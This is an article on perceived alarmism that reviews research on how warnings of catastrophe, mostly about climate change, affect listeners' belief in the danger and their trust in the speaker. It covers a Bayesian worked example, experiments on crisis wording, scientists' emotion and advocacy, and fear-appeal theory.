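# Perceived alarmism: how warnings of catastrophe affect trust in the people who give them

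## How listeners judge a warning and the person who gives it

Perceived alarmism is an audience's judgement that a speaker overstates a danger, whether or not the speaker does. Anyone who warns others as part of their work can be judged this way, including climate scientists, doctors, weather forecasters and, more recently, researchers who think advanced artificial intelligence could kill all humans. Listeners who consider someone an alarmist may also give less weight to what that person says on other subjects. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied parts of this process since the 1950s, usually under other names, and most of the evidence concerns climate change, health and severe weather.

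The definition leaves open whether the audience is right. Some speakers exaggerate without anyone noticing, while others describe a danger accurately and still seem alarmist. A related term, apocalyptic framing, describes the message rather than the audience's reaction. It means presenting a danger as the end of humanity, civilisation or a liveable world. This framing can make a speaker seem alarmist, but it doesn't always. A congregation may hear a sermon about the end of the world without thinking the preacher is exaggerating, while some readers see a dry technical forecast of sea-level rise as scaremongering.

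Researchers do not seem to have a standard scale for perceived alarmism. The closest regular measurement comes from the polling company Gallup, which asks Americans whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 32% of adults thought it did, 44% thought the news underestimated the problem, and 21% thought the coverage was about right. Among Republicans, 71% thought the news exaggerated, compared with 3% of Democrats. The two groups follow different news, but differences in coverage alone probably don't explain so wide a gap. Because the question is about news in general, the answers reveal little about how people judge a particular speaker.

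### What it means to trust a speaker

Source credibility is how competent, honest and well-meaning an audience thinks a speaker is. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023) reviewed nearly 70 years of research on the idea. Early studies divided it into expertise and trustworthiness. Some later researchers added goodwill, the speaker's good intentions towards others, which goes back to Aristotle's account of persuasion. The review also distinguishes credibility, a judgement that a listener forms in a particular situation, from trust, an attitude based on past experience. Many studies use the two words interchangeably.

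In 1999 James McCroskey and Jason Teven published a questionnaire that covers competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, and *Source Credibility Measures* gives its full text. Respondents rate a person on 18 seven-point scales, six for each quality, with opposite descriptions at either end. Examples are "expert" and "inexpert" for competence, "phony" and "genuine" for trustworthiness, and "has my interests at heart" and its opposite for goodwill. Each speaker gets three scores, which researchers are not supposed to add together because they measure different things, even though they tend to rise and fall together.

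Other researchers do use a single total. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people 12 questions about scientists and combined the answers into one index. The average was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with competence at 4.02, integrity at 3.58, benevolence at 3.55 and openness to feedback at 3.33. While 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most scientists were honest, and another 31% chose the midpoint. A scientist who issues a warning is therefore speaking to many people who think she is qualified but are unsure whether she is honest.

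Listeners who call a speaker alarmist may doubt the speaker's competence, honesty or goodwill, and a single trust score does not show which. One listener may think the speaker misread the evidence, which is a doubt about competence. Another may think the speaker knows the danger is smaller and exaggerates it on purpose, which is a doubt about honesty that more credentials will do little to answer. A frightened speaker may even keep a reputation for sincerity and goodwill while losing one for judgement.

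### Believing the message, fearing the danger and acting on it

Message credibility is how true an audience thinks a particular message is, regardless of who gives it. Appelman and Sundar (2016), in *Measuring message credibility*, proposed measuring it by asking readers how well three adjectives (accurate, authentic and believable) describe a text. Huang, Yang and Chu (2022), in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, used the same adjectives when they showed people short messages about climate damage. Message credibility is distinct from source credibility, since someone can believe a report and distrust the person who delivers it. However, Hanimann and colleagues found that most studies define the two separately but use measures that do not keep them apart, so a published result about "credibility" may concern the speaker, the text or a mixture of the two.

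Belief in a danger depends on much more than the latest message, and it does not automatically lead to fear or action. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 61% of Americans thought the effects of global warming had already begun, but only 45% expected it to threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime, and 44% worried about it a great deal. Action is harder to change than belief or worry. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024), telling participants how much climate scientists agree slightly increased belief and worry but did not directly increase support for public action. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the messages tested increased donations to environmental causes.

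Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by asking about each one separately. In the *Questionnaire* for a recent megastudy, a large experiment that compares many interventions at once, participants rate climate scientists on 12 sliders for competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. On other pages, they rate the accuracy of the claim that human activities cause climate change, report how concerned they are and which policies they support, and decide how to split a possible $10 bonus between themselves and a meteorological society. Researchers can use such data to detect a message that raises concern but lowers trust, which a study with only one outcome would record as simply a success or a failure.

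### Learning about the danger and the speaker at once

A surprising message can make a listener believe the claim more but trust the speaker less, because the listener can explain it in two ways. The claim may be true, or the speaker may be someone who would say such things even if they were false. Unless the listener can check, it is sensible to give some weight to both.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, compared two mathematical models of how listeners judge a claim and its speaker together. In both, the listener uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to update how likely the claim is and how reliable the speaker is. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable speaker reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Hearing a claim therefore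 lowers the listener's trust in the speaker if the claim had seemed less than 50% likely, and raises it if the claim had seemed more likely than that. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for speakers who are wrong more often than chance, whose claims the listener treats as evidence for the opposite. A warning from someone with that reputation would make the danger seem less likely than it did before.

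An example with invented numbers shows how much a warning can affect trust in the speaker. A listener thinks there is a 70% chance that the speaker is careful and a 30% chance that the speaker is an alarmist who always warns. A careful speaker warns in 90% of cases where a danger is real and in 10% of cases where it is not. Before hearing anything, the listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real.

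In 10,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, the speaker is careful in 7,000 and an alarmist in 3,000. Careful speakers warn in 315 of the 350 situations where the danger is real and, by mistake, in 665 of the 6,650 where it is not. Alarmists warn in all 3,000 of theirs, although the danger is real in only 150. Of the resulting 3,980 warnings, 465 (about 12%) are about a real danger and 980 (about 25%) come from careful speakers. A single warning therefore raises the listener's belief in the danger from 5% to about 12% and lowers their trust that the speaker is careful from 70% to about 25%.

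In symbols, let *p* be the listener's initial belief in the danger and *t* the initial trust that the speaker is careful. The chance of hearing a warning at all is *W* = *t*(0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *t*). After a warning:

- belief in the danger becomes *p*(0.9*t* + 1 − *t*) / *W*
- trust that the speaker is careful becomes *t*(0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) / *W*

With *t* fixed at 70%, the result depends heavily on how plausible the danger seemed to begin with.

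| Belief in the danger before the warning | Belief after | Trust after (70% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2% | about 20% |
| 5% | about 12% | about 25% |
| 20% | about 39% | about 38% |
| 50% | about 72% | about 54% |
| 80% | about 91% | about 63% |

The speaker uses the same words in every row but loses far more trust with an audience that finds the danger implausible, which is often the audience the speaker most needs to reach. This loss can happen even when the speaker is careful and correct and the listener has applied the rule properly. It happens before anyone knows whether the danger will appear, and trust falls further if it doesn't.

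Suspicion also weakens the warning itself. If the listener had been certain that the speaker was careful, the warning would have raised their belief from 5% to about 32%, instead of to 12%. The loss of trust also weakens the speaker's later warnings about other subjects. If the same speaker later warns of an unrelated danger that the listener thinks is 50% likely, the listener's belief rises only to about 56%, when it would have risen to about 72% at the original level of trust.

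The details depend on what kind of unreliable speaker the listener has in mind. The alarmist in the example always warns, so a warning can never raise trust in the speaker, however plausible the danger. If the listener instead suspects someone who warns at random half the time, the warning about the 5% danger still lowers trust more, cutting it to about 40%, while the warning about the 50% danger leaves it at 70%.

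### Evidence that people revise both beliefs

Collins and colleagues used everyday claims to test whether people judge a speaker's reliability by how expected the claim is. In one experiment, 131 participants rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading the speaker's claim. For example, some read that Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough, while others read that he recommended Valium. Across the topics, reliability ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points after expected claims and fell by 1.12 points after unexpected ones. A repeat with 79 people also found a rise after expected claims, but the estimated fall of 0.2 points after unexpected ones was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

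A further experiment, with 416 participants, is more relevant to the worry that alarmists lose credibility on other subjects. With no mention of reliability, participants read an expected or unexpected claim by a speaker, then rated how convincing they found a second, neutral claim by the same person, for example that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They rated the second claim 0.64 points out of 10 higher when the first was expected. The unexpected claims only sounded unlikely, and participants had no proof that they were false. However, none of the claims was a warning of catastrophe, and claims about coughs and horse races don't involve the fear or politics of a real alarm.

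Near-unanimous agreement among scientists, like a surprising warning, can be hard to interpret. It may mean that skilled people have converged on the truth, or that the whole field is biased. In an experiment reported in *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants reported their own belief in human-caused climate change and rated the scientists' skill, meaning their ability to discover the truth, and their bias, meaning their tendency to take a position whatever the evidence.

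In the control group of 847 people, who received no other information, each extra percentage point of consensus raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who supported the consensus by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. The team estimated that these changed views of scientists, chiefly of their skill, accounted for 45% of the total effect of consensus on belief. The share was 40% in an additional sample of 521 people and 9% in another of 1,446, so its size is still very uncertain. For 26% of participants, more consensus generally lowered belief.

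The same participants rated the scientists and the climate claim together, so it is hard to tell which judgement drove the other. A test on the rest of the sample helps somewhat. Orchinik and colleagues showed 837 people a paragraph on the long history and methods of climate science, which did not directly address how likely human-caused warming is. These readers rated the skill of scientists who support the consensus about 2 points higher than the control group did, and their belief in human-caused climate change was also about 2 points higher. A different text, on the institutions that restrain bias, raised perceived skill by a similar amount but had a less certain effect on belief. Neither text changed perceived bias much. The experiment supports the idea that people learn about speakers from what they say, but it did not involve alarming language and the consensus levels were hypothetical,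 so its numbers do not apply to warnings.

### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes a listener who only calculates, but real listeners may feel frightened, insulted or bored, and the model has no term for tone. It also describes the speaker by a single quality, carefulness, although perceived skill and perceived bias rose together in the consensus experiment. Suspected motives, such as money or attention, would need a separate term.

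The model also represents a warning as a bare assertion. Collins and colleagues distinguish between a speaker whose endorsement is itself the evidence and one who passes on evidence from elsewhere, as a doctor does with a laboratory result. A speaker who explains the grounds for a warning gives listeners something to weigh besides the speaker's reputation, so a surprising claim may reduce trust less than the table suggests.

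Group loyalty is perhaps the most serious omission. Huang and colleagues point out that people want to stay connected to their own group and may judge new information by that group's values. In their experiments, liberal-leaning participants found a climate message about harm and fairness more credible than one about loyalty, authority or purity, and the difference was smaller among conservative-leaning participants. MacInnes, Hornsey and colleagues (2026), in *Who do we trust on climate change, and why?*, analysed a survey of 6,479 people in 13 countries and found that climate sceptics trusted every kind of source less than believers did. The gap was widest for climate experts and almost vanished for "people like me". Sceptics also put relatively more weight than believers did on whether a speaker avoided dismissing opposing views. Sceptics' low trust in experts fits the two-way model, since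 experts repeatedly tell them things they find implausible. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether disbelief lowered trust or low trust came first.

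## What alarming language about climate does to trust, belief and action

A climate warning can sound alarming in several ways. It may use strong words, such as "emergency" instead of "change". Its content may be bleak, with long descriptions of floods, famines and deaths. The speaker may also express emotion, for example by admitting to being scared. Arguments about alarmism often treat these as the same thing, although a scientist can describe a catastrophe without showing emotion, and a newspaper can use the word "crisis" in a hopeful story about solar panels. Studies that varied them separately found that each had different effects. Strong words have very little effect, and scientists who express fear do not seem to lose credibility. Bleak content has larger and more mixed effects, but researchers have rarely measured how it affects trust in the speaker.

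### Strong words and the credibility of news

In 2019 the *Guardian* announced that it would replace "climate change" with "climate emergency", "crisis" or "breakdown", terms like those many campaigners were already using. *Upping the ante* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested how such terms affect readers. Its 2,333 participants (New Statesman, 2021) read invented tweets that said "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Each tweet was attributed to the Associated Press and showed a headline, an image and the opening of a story (Axios, *What moves the climate communications needle*, 2021). Some participants read about impacts, such as wildfires and threats to public health, some about actions, such as youth protests and state climate plans, and some about both.

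Feldman and Hart found that readers rated posts using "climate emergency" as slightly less credible and newsworthy than posts using "climate change". The choice of term made no difference to fear, hope, belief that people can tackle the problem together, support for climate policies or intentions to take political action. These results don't support the claim by some commentators, such as Hoffman (2021), that alarmist phrasing had made people less engaged.

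It is unclear why "emergency" reduced credibility somewhat when "crisis" did not. Grist, an environmental news site, suggested that the phrase might sound alarmist, which would make readers doubt the facts. It might also sound partisan, which would make them doubt the reporter's independence. Activists had pressed governments to declare climate emergencies, and by 2021 about 2,000 cities, councils and countries had done so, so readers may have thought a reporter who used the phrase sided with the campaigners. A small difference on one term could also be chance. The ratings concern news posts, and a reader who finds one post less credible may think no worse of the Associated Press.

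The subject of the stories mattered more than the vocabulary. News about impacts raised fear and lowered people's confidence that action could help, and readers found it less credible than news about action. This difference may have arisen because stories about action gained credibility rather than because stories about impacts lost it. Either way, an editor who wanted to seem less alarmist would achieve more by changing what the story was about than by replacing "climate emergency" with "climate change".

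### Scientists who say they are scared

In 2022 Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist, chained himself to a JPMorgan bank in Los Angeles and gave an emotional speech about decades of ignored warnings. Many of his colleagues avoid showing emotion in public because they expect it to damage their credibility. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025) tested that expectation in *Narratives of hope and concern* by showing 882 Americans a blog post by an invented climate scientist, Professor Wilson. In one version he wrote that he was "extremely scared" because society would find it so hard to change. In another he was confident that people could limit the damage, and in a third he expressed no emotion. Half of the participants also read a story about a heat wave that closed his children's school, and the other half read government statistics on heat waves.

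Participants had to stay on the post for at least 20 seconds. They then rated Professor Wilson on eight qualities, including expertise, honesty and care for society, and answered questions about climate change. The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Professor Wilson's tone | His credibility | Emotional intensity of the post | Perceived risk of climate change | Willingness to act |
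|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.86 | 3.87 | 4.76 | 4.11 |
| Pessimistic | 5.01 | 4.55 | 4.86 | 4.10 |
| Optimistic | 5.02 | 3.98 | 4.80 | 3.99 |

Only the ratings of emotional intensity differed by more than chance would explain. Readers found the frightened professor's post more intense, but they did not see climate change as a greater risk, become more willing to act on it, or trust him less. Any loss of trust that the study failed to detect is probably small. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of pessimism on credibility, compared with a neutral tone, between a loss of about 0.05 points and a gain of about 0.35.

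The effect of tone varied somewhat with the format of the post. Among people who read the heat-wave story, the professor scored 5.18 for credibility when he was optimistic and 4.70 when he was neutral, perhaps because it seems odd for a father to describe his children's school closing without showing any feeling. The pessimistic version did not differ reliably from either. Among people who read the statistics, tone made no reliable difference to credibility, although they were less willing to act after the optimistic version (3.77) than after the neutral one (4.24). Van Eck and van der Meer conclude that scientists should match their tone to their material, showing feeling in personal stories and staying neutral in factual accounts. Their credibility results support the advice about stories better than the advice about facts.

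However, Professor Wilson was not much of an alarmist. He gave the same underlying information whatever emotion he expressed, and no version predicted the end of civilisation. The experiment is therefore a good test of expressed emotion but a poor guide to how people would judge a scientist who made an extreme forecast. A smaller experiment, described in *Climate change or catastrophe* (2024), came closer to ordinary fear-based campaigning. In it, 241 people read an invented interview with a climate scientist, with or without fearful language. Fearful language did not damage the scientist's credibility when the interview also included a concrete recommendation for action.

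### Scientists who call for action

Warnings usually come with demands, and scientists worry about those too. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested the effect of demands in an experiment they published in 2017. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* had described it the year before. The researchers wrote six Facebook posts for a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson, which ranged from reporting that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million to recommending specific measures, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants. More than 1,200 people then rated Wilson and the scientific community.

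His credibility hardly changed from one post to the next, and neither did that of scientists in general. The exception was a call for more nuclear power plants, which slightly lowered his credibility. The team thought people had reacted to that particular policy rather than to a scientist recommending a policy. That would also explain why scientists and their critics can disagree so sharply about advocacy, since each side may be thinking of a different policy.

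Facebook posts are a mild form of advocacy, and the experiment did not cover rallies, opinion articles or civil disobedience. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, wrote a commentary to accompany the study. He welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to say or do anything without considering the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

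A more recent Dutch experiment also found that advocacy posed little danger to a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people an article in which a professor explained that gardens with plants keep cities cooler than paved ones. In the advocacy version, he also told readers to remove their garden tiles, mentioned that he had removed his own and said the government should do more. Readers rated the advocate as slightly more credible than the neutral professor, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and more concerned about society, but the averages for all versions were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. Readers of the advocacy version did not, on the whole, feel more called to change their gardens.

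Paving is one of the least controversial topics in climate policy, yet the two versions still divided readers slightly. People who cared less about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor, while people who cared more found him more credible. A speaker's average credibility can therefore stay the same, or even rise, while listeners who were already doubtful trust him less. Van Sebille and colleagues point out that the effect was small and that each group may have favoured a speaker who agreed with it.

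Other evidence is less reassuring. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), a research plan for an experiment in the United States, cites a 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland. In that study, people who received a message about the need to change individual behaviour or public policy tended to trust climate scientists less. The study measured trust in climate scientists as a group, whereas the Dutch experiment measured the credibility of one named professor who had already done what he asked of others. The difference might explain the conflicting results, but no experiment seems to have tested this directly.

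The megastudy should eventually give better estimates of what raises trust in climate scientists. Its organisers chose 20 short texts and chatbot conversations from more than 100 proposals and will compare them all with the same control group. They had collected no data when they registered the plan on 15 April 2026, and do not appear to have published results since. The results may not reveal much about alarm, because the summaries of the 20 interventions cover topics such as peer review, the accuracy of old climate models and research funding. The closest to a warning is an interview with Erik van Sebille, the lead author of the garden study, who mentions the harm climate change does to oceans and people and how much he cares about preventing it.

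### Strong words, belief and action

The evidence suggests that campaigners add little urgency by using strong words, even if those words do little harm to their credibility. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". In the USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change*, the researchers report that the three newer terms did not increase people's sense of urgency, support for climate policies or willingness to act. On these measures, "climate change" and "global warming" did as well as "crisis" and "emergency", and sometimes better, while "climate justice" consistently did worst.

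The researchers' explanation is that people respond less to unfamiliar terms, which is consistent with "climate justice" being the least familiar of the five. Republicans, Democrats and independents reacted similarly, so the stronger terms did not put off conservatives in particular.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found a similar result. Some of its 10,527 participants read a longer version of the consensus message, which added that scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The addition made the message neither more nor less effective. Both versions worked better on people with right-leaning views and on people with less trust in climate scientists, who had underestimated the agreement by more and so had more to learn. If the word "crisis" provoked sceptics strongly, the longer message should have been less effective with them.

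Earlier studies gave more cause for concern. Grist reports that college students in a 2013 experiment worried least about warming after a passage about the "climate crisis" and most after one about "climate disruption". *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, a 2020 study of the Taiwanese public, found that "crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart found neither effect among Americans, and Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found no party difference in a sample more than twice as large. Taiwan may be different, or the words may have been newer and more surprising to participants in the earlier studies.

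### Bleak content in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of a bleak message and one of the few that measured several kinds of response. It compared 11 interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a text in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style, which listed scientific facts about the effects of climate change taken from news and other media. The control group read a passage from a literary work.

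All participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid to have a real tree planted for each page.

The gloomy text raised people's willingness to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention. Willingness also rose among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. However, the result does not show that people would share the gloomy text itself, and sharing a tip takes almost no effort.

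Belief was harder to change. The most successful intervention, which described recent disasters in the participant's own country, raised belief by only 2.3 points, so the average effect of the gloomy text was smaller than that. Belief had little room to rise because it already averaged about 86 out of 100 across the whole sample. None of the 11 interventions, including the gloomy text, clearly lowered average belief or average policy support.

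The gloomy text lowered support for climate policies among conservatives but not among liberals, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 51,224 participants from 60 of the countries. The effect on the two groups differed by about 1.7 points out of 100. The text did not reliably change belief in climate change in either group. The study divided each country's participants at the midpoint of that country's range of political views, so "conservative" means to the right of the typical participant in the same country.

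That difference should be treated with some caution, because the researchers made the same comparison for all 11 interventions and only this one showed a clear political difference in policy support. Even if none of the interventions had affected the two sides differently, there was a roughly 30% chance that at least one comparison would look this strong. But Vlasceanu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted people by belief instead of politics. The gloomy text lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65 out of 100. The backlash is probably real but small, although the team had to estimate initial belief because participants reported theirs only after reading, and both analyses use much of the same data.

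Conservatives who read the gloomy text supported climate policies less, although their belief in the danger did not reliably change. This seems different from the reaction in the previous section's worked example, where the warning raised belief in the danger. The conservatives may have felt that someone was using frightening facts to push them towards taxes and regulations they already disliked, but this is a guess, because the survey had no question about it.

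### Did the gloomy text discourage people from acting?

People who read the gloomy text also completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task. The effect appeared among both liberals and conservatives. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention that the text may have made readers despair and decide that a few trees were useless against so large a problem. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and it is one reason communicators recommend telling people what they can do.

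Other results from the same experiment make despair a less convincing explanation. Three more interventions reduced tree planting on both the political left and right, and two of them were not gloomy. One asked participants to write a letter to a child about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable, and the other invited them to join fellow citizens who were already cutting their emissions. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and the planting task came at the end of the survey, so many participants may have been tired or short of time. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so fatigue may not fully explain the results either.

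Conservatives' support for climate policies seems to have fallen more because of what they read than because of how long they spent on it. The letter to a child also took a long time, but it raised support among both liberals and conservatives, so fatigue would not explain the fall.

Gloomy messages were also not the only ones that failed to increase planting, since none of the 11 interventions led to more planting than in the control group before the adjustment for time. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, a study of 13,000 Americans, likewise found that no message increased donations, even though the most successful ones changed beliefs, for example by describing the scientific consensus and preparing readers for attempts to deny it. Short texts of any kind seem poor at getting people to give up time or money.

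Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure trust in whoever wrote the texts, and the gloomy text had no prominent author for readers to blame. Their experiment, the largest on bleak content, therefore does not show whether speakers lose credibility when they predict catastrophe. The best evidence on that is still Feldman and Hart's comparison of stories about climate impacts with stories about action.

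### Who rejects dire messages, and why

An influential explanation for why people reject dire messages concerns fairness. Many people believe that the world is basically just and that people tend to get what they deserve. Climate change threatens this belief because it will harm children and others who did nothing to cause it. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer argued that people who hold this belief strongly can resolve the conflict by doubting that the danger exists. They tested the idea in two small experiments.

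In the first study, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about how just they thought the world was and how sceptical they were about global warming. Later they read a news-style article that opened with the same scientific facts in both versions. Half the students read a version that ended with the terrible consequences that might follow, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

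That experiment did not show whether belief in a just world was itself the cause, because people who hold it may also differ from others in other ways. In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change the belief. They asked 45 people from around the United States to unscramble sentences, which suggested to some that the world is just and to others that it is not. Everyone then watched videos that used children in danger to represent the threat of global warming. Those who had unscrambled the "just world" sentences were afterwards more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

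The two experiments complement each other well, but they are very small. With 45 people in two groups, researchers have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is larger than about 0.8 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The fear in Professor Wilson's blog post raised its emotional intensity by about 0.4 standard deviations, and that was a direct reaction to what people had just read. Unscrambling a handful of sentences would have to change people's view of climate change twice as much to have a good chance of being detected. Small studies that do report such an effect have often overestimated it. No direct replication of either experiment seems to have been published.

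The 63-country study had around 5,000 people in each group, and its gloomy text did not reliably lower belief among liberals or conservatives. This counts against the broad lesson many people have drawn from Feinberg and Willer, that dire messages make the public more sceptical. It does not refute their narrower claim about people who believe in a just world. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not sort participants by that belief, so the average could have masked a rise in scepticism among some of them. They also compared a gloomy text with an unrelated passage, whereas Feinberg and Willer's first experiment compared a dire ending with a hopeful one. A new experiment with a few thousand participants, a measure of just-world belief, and gloomy, hopeful and unrelated texts could settle the matter fairly cheaply.

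For now, a person's existing views about climate change are a better guide to who will resist. Policy support fell after the gloomy text among conservatives and people with low to moderate belief, and the Dutch readers who thought less of the advocating professor were those least concerned about the climate. Existing trust may matter too. In van Eck and van der Meer's experiment, people with more trust in climate scientists responded better to a personal story in a neutral or optimistic tone than to neutral statistics. A dire message conflicts more than a mild one with what doubtful people already think, which could explain these results without a special theory of fear.

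The policy that accompanies a warning may itself provoke resistance. Kotcher's fictional meteorologist lost credibility when he proposed a policy on nuclear power but not when he proposed one on coal, though he presented both as answers to the same problem. A speaker who combines a frightening forecast with an unpopular remedy may therefore be unable to tell which one put people off. Experiments that vary the forecast and the remedy separately could distinguish their effects, but most of the studies here varied only one.

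### What a single exposure can reveal

Most of these studies measured people's responses minutes after they read one message or a few. The average intervention in the 63-country study took about five minutes or less. Feldman and Hart's participants read a few tweets, and van Eck and van der Meer's read one blog post. People who follow the news may come across hundreds of climate warnings in a year, often from the same scientists and campaigners.

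Long-term exposure to "crisis" and "emergency" might build support for action or lead some people to stop paying attention, according to Axios. Feldman told Grist that readers might no longer notice the difference between the terms. One report had found that "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, while the use of "climate emergency" had grown 76-fold. If readers no longer notice the difference, the weak effects in her experiment partly reflect how common the words had already become, and readers might have responded differently to the first newspaper to use them.

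The lack of repetition limits the findings on trust in a speaker more seriously than those on belief in climate change. Professor Wilson, Dr Wilson and the Dutch gardening professor were all invented, so participants knew of no past predictions or political allies. A reputation for alarmism normally develops over years, as listeners compare earlier warnings with what happened and hear what others say about the speaker. A loss of trust too small to detect after one blog post could add up over many, or listeners could get used to the speaker and lose no more trust. In the megastudy on trust in climate scientists, researchers plan to question some participants again after about a week, which will help to show how long the effect of one text lasts. To learn how a reputation builds up, researchers would have to give the same people repeated warnings from the same speaker over months.

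## Fear without a way to act

Guides to public communication often advise speakers not to frighten people without telling them what they can do. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide from an American university consortium, gives the usual reason, which is that such warnings can backfire. People who see no way to reduce a risk may instead reduce their fear by denying the risk or distancing themselves from it.

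Another way to stop being afraid is to decide that the speaker is exaggerating. If frightened listeners often do this, some speakers may seem alarmist mainly because they offered no remedy, and offering a good one would protect their credibility as well as encourage action. Experiments provide fairly strong evidence that frightening messages are more persuasive when they include a remedy. There is much less evidence that leaving it out damages trust in the speaker, partly because researchers have seldom measured that trust.

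Most of this research is about fear appeals, which are messages, such as advertisements about the diseases smoking causes, that describe a threat to persuade people to act against it. Researchers use the term "efficacy information" for the part of a message that tells people what to do, that it works and that they can do it.

### How fear can turn into rejection

In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of how people respond to frightening messages. According to the model, they may try to control either the danger or their fear. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte applied the model to environmental and technological hazards and explained what determines which response occurs.

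The audience first judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop paying attention. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded. People tended to assume that their own homes had less radon than average and to underestimate the harm it does.

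If the threat seems serious, the audience then judges whether they can do anything about it. They need to believe that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will plan to wear it, while someone who thinks it is too late to prevent the disease may try not to think about it. When a message contains no efficacy information, people rely on what they already believe.

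Witte argues that people weigh the efficacy of a remedy against the threat. While efficacy seems greater, a stronger threat makes them more willing to follow the advice. Once the threat seems greater, they begin to manage their fear instead, and a more frightening warning only strengthens their resistance. An audience with moderate confidence in a remedy may therefore respond well as the threat increases, then suddenly reject the warning past what Witte calls the critical point. People with no confidence in any remedy reject it from the start, and people with high confidence never reach that point.

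Defensive rejection means easing fear by denying the threat, avoiding the message or disparaging its source. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy on College Students' Social Distancing*, call criticism of a message or its source "message derogation". Their examples are thinking that a message exaggerates the threat or that its source is deliberately manipulating people's feelings. A listener who thinks the message exaggerates is close to judging the speaker alarmist, and one who suspects manipulation doubts the speaker's honesty. If the model is right, a speaker presenting the same evidence could seem alarmist to people who feel helpless and reasonable to people who know what to do.

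Telling people not to worry does not make them feel more able to act. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, European governments tended to reassure citizens that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted information on preventing accidents and on the effects of radioactivity. Witte concludes that the authorities should have given clear instructions for an emergency instead of concentrating on how unlikely one was.

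### Does a warning without a remedy backfire?

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, address this question, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when paired with high-efficacy messages. They produced the most defensive responses when paired with low-efficacy messages, as the model predicts.

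Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed poor methods for inconsistent results in research on threatening messages. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, which left six studies. In these, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. The effect was 0.31 standard deviations for greater threat and 0.71 for greater efficacy. They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign makes people feel more able to act.

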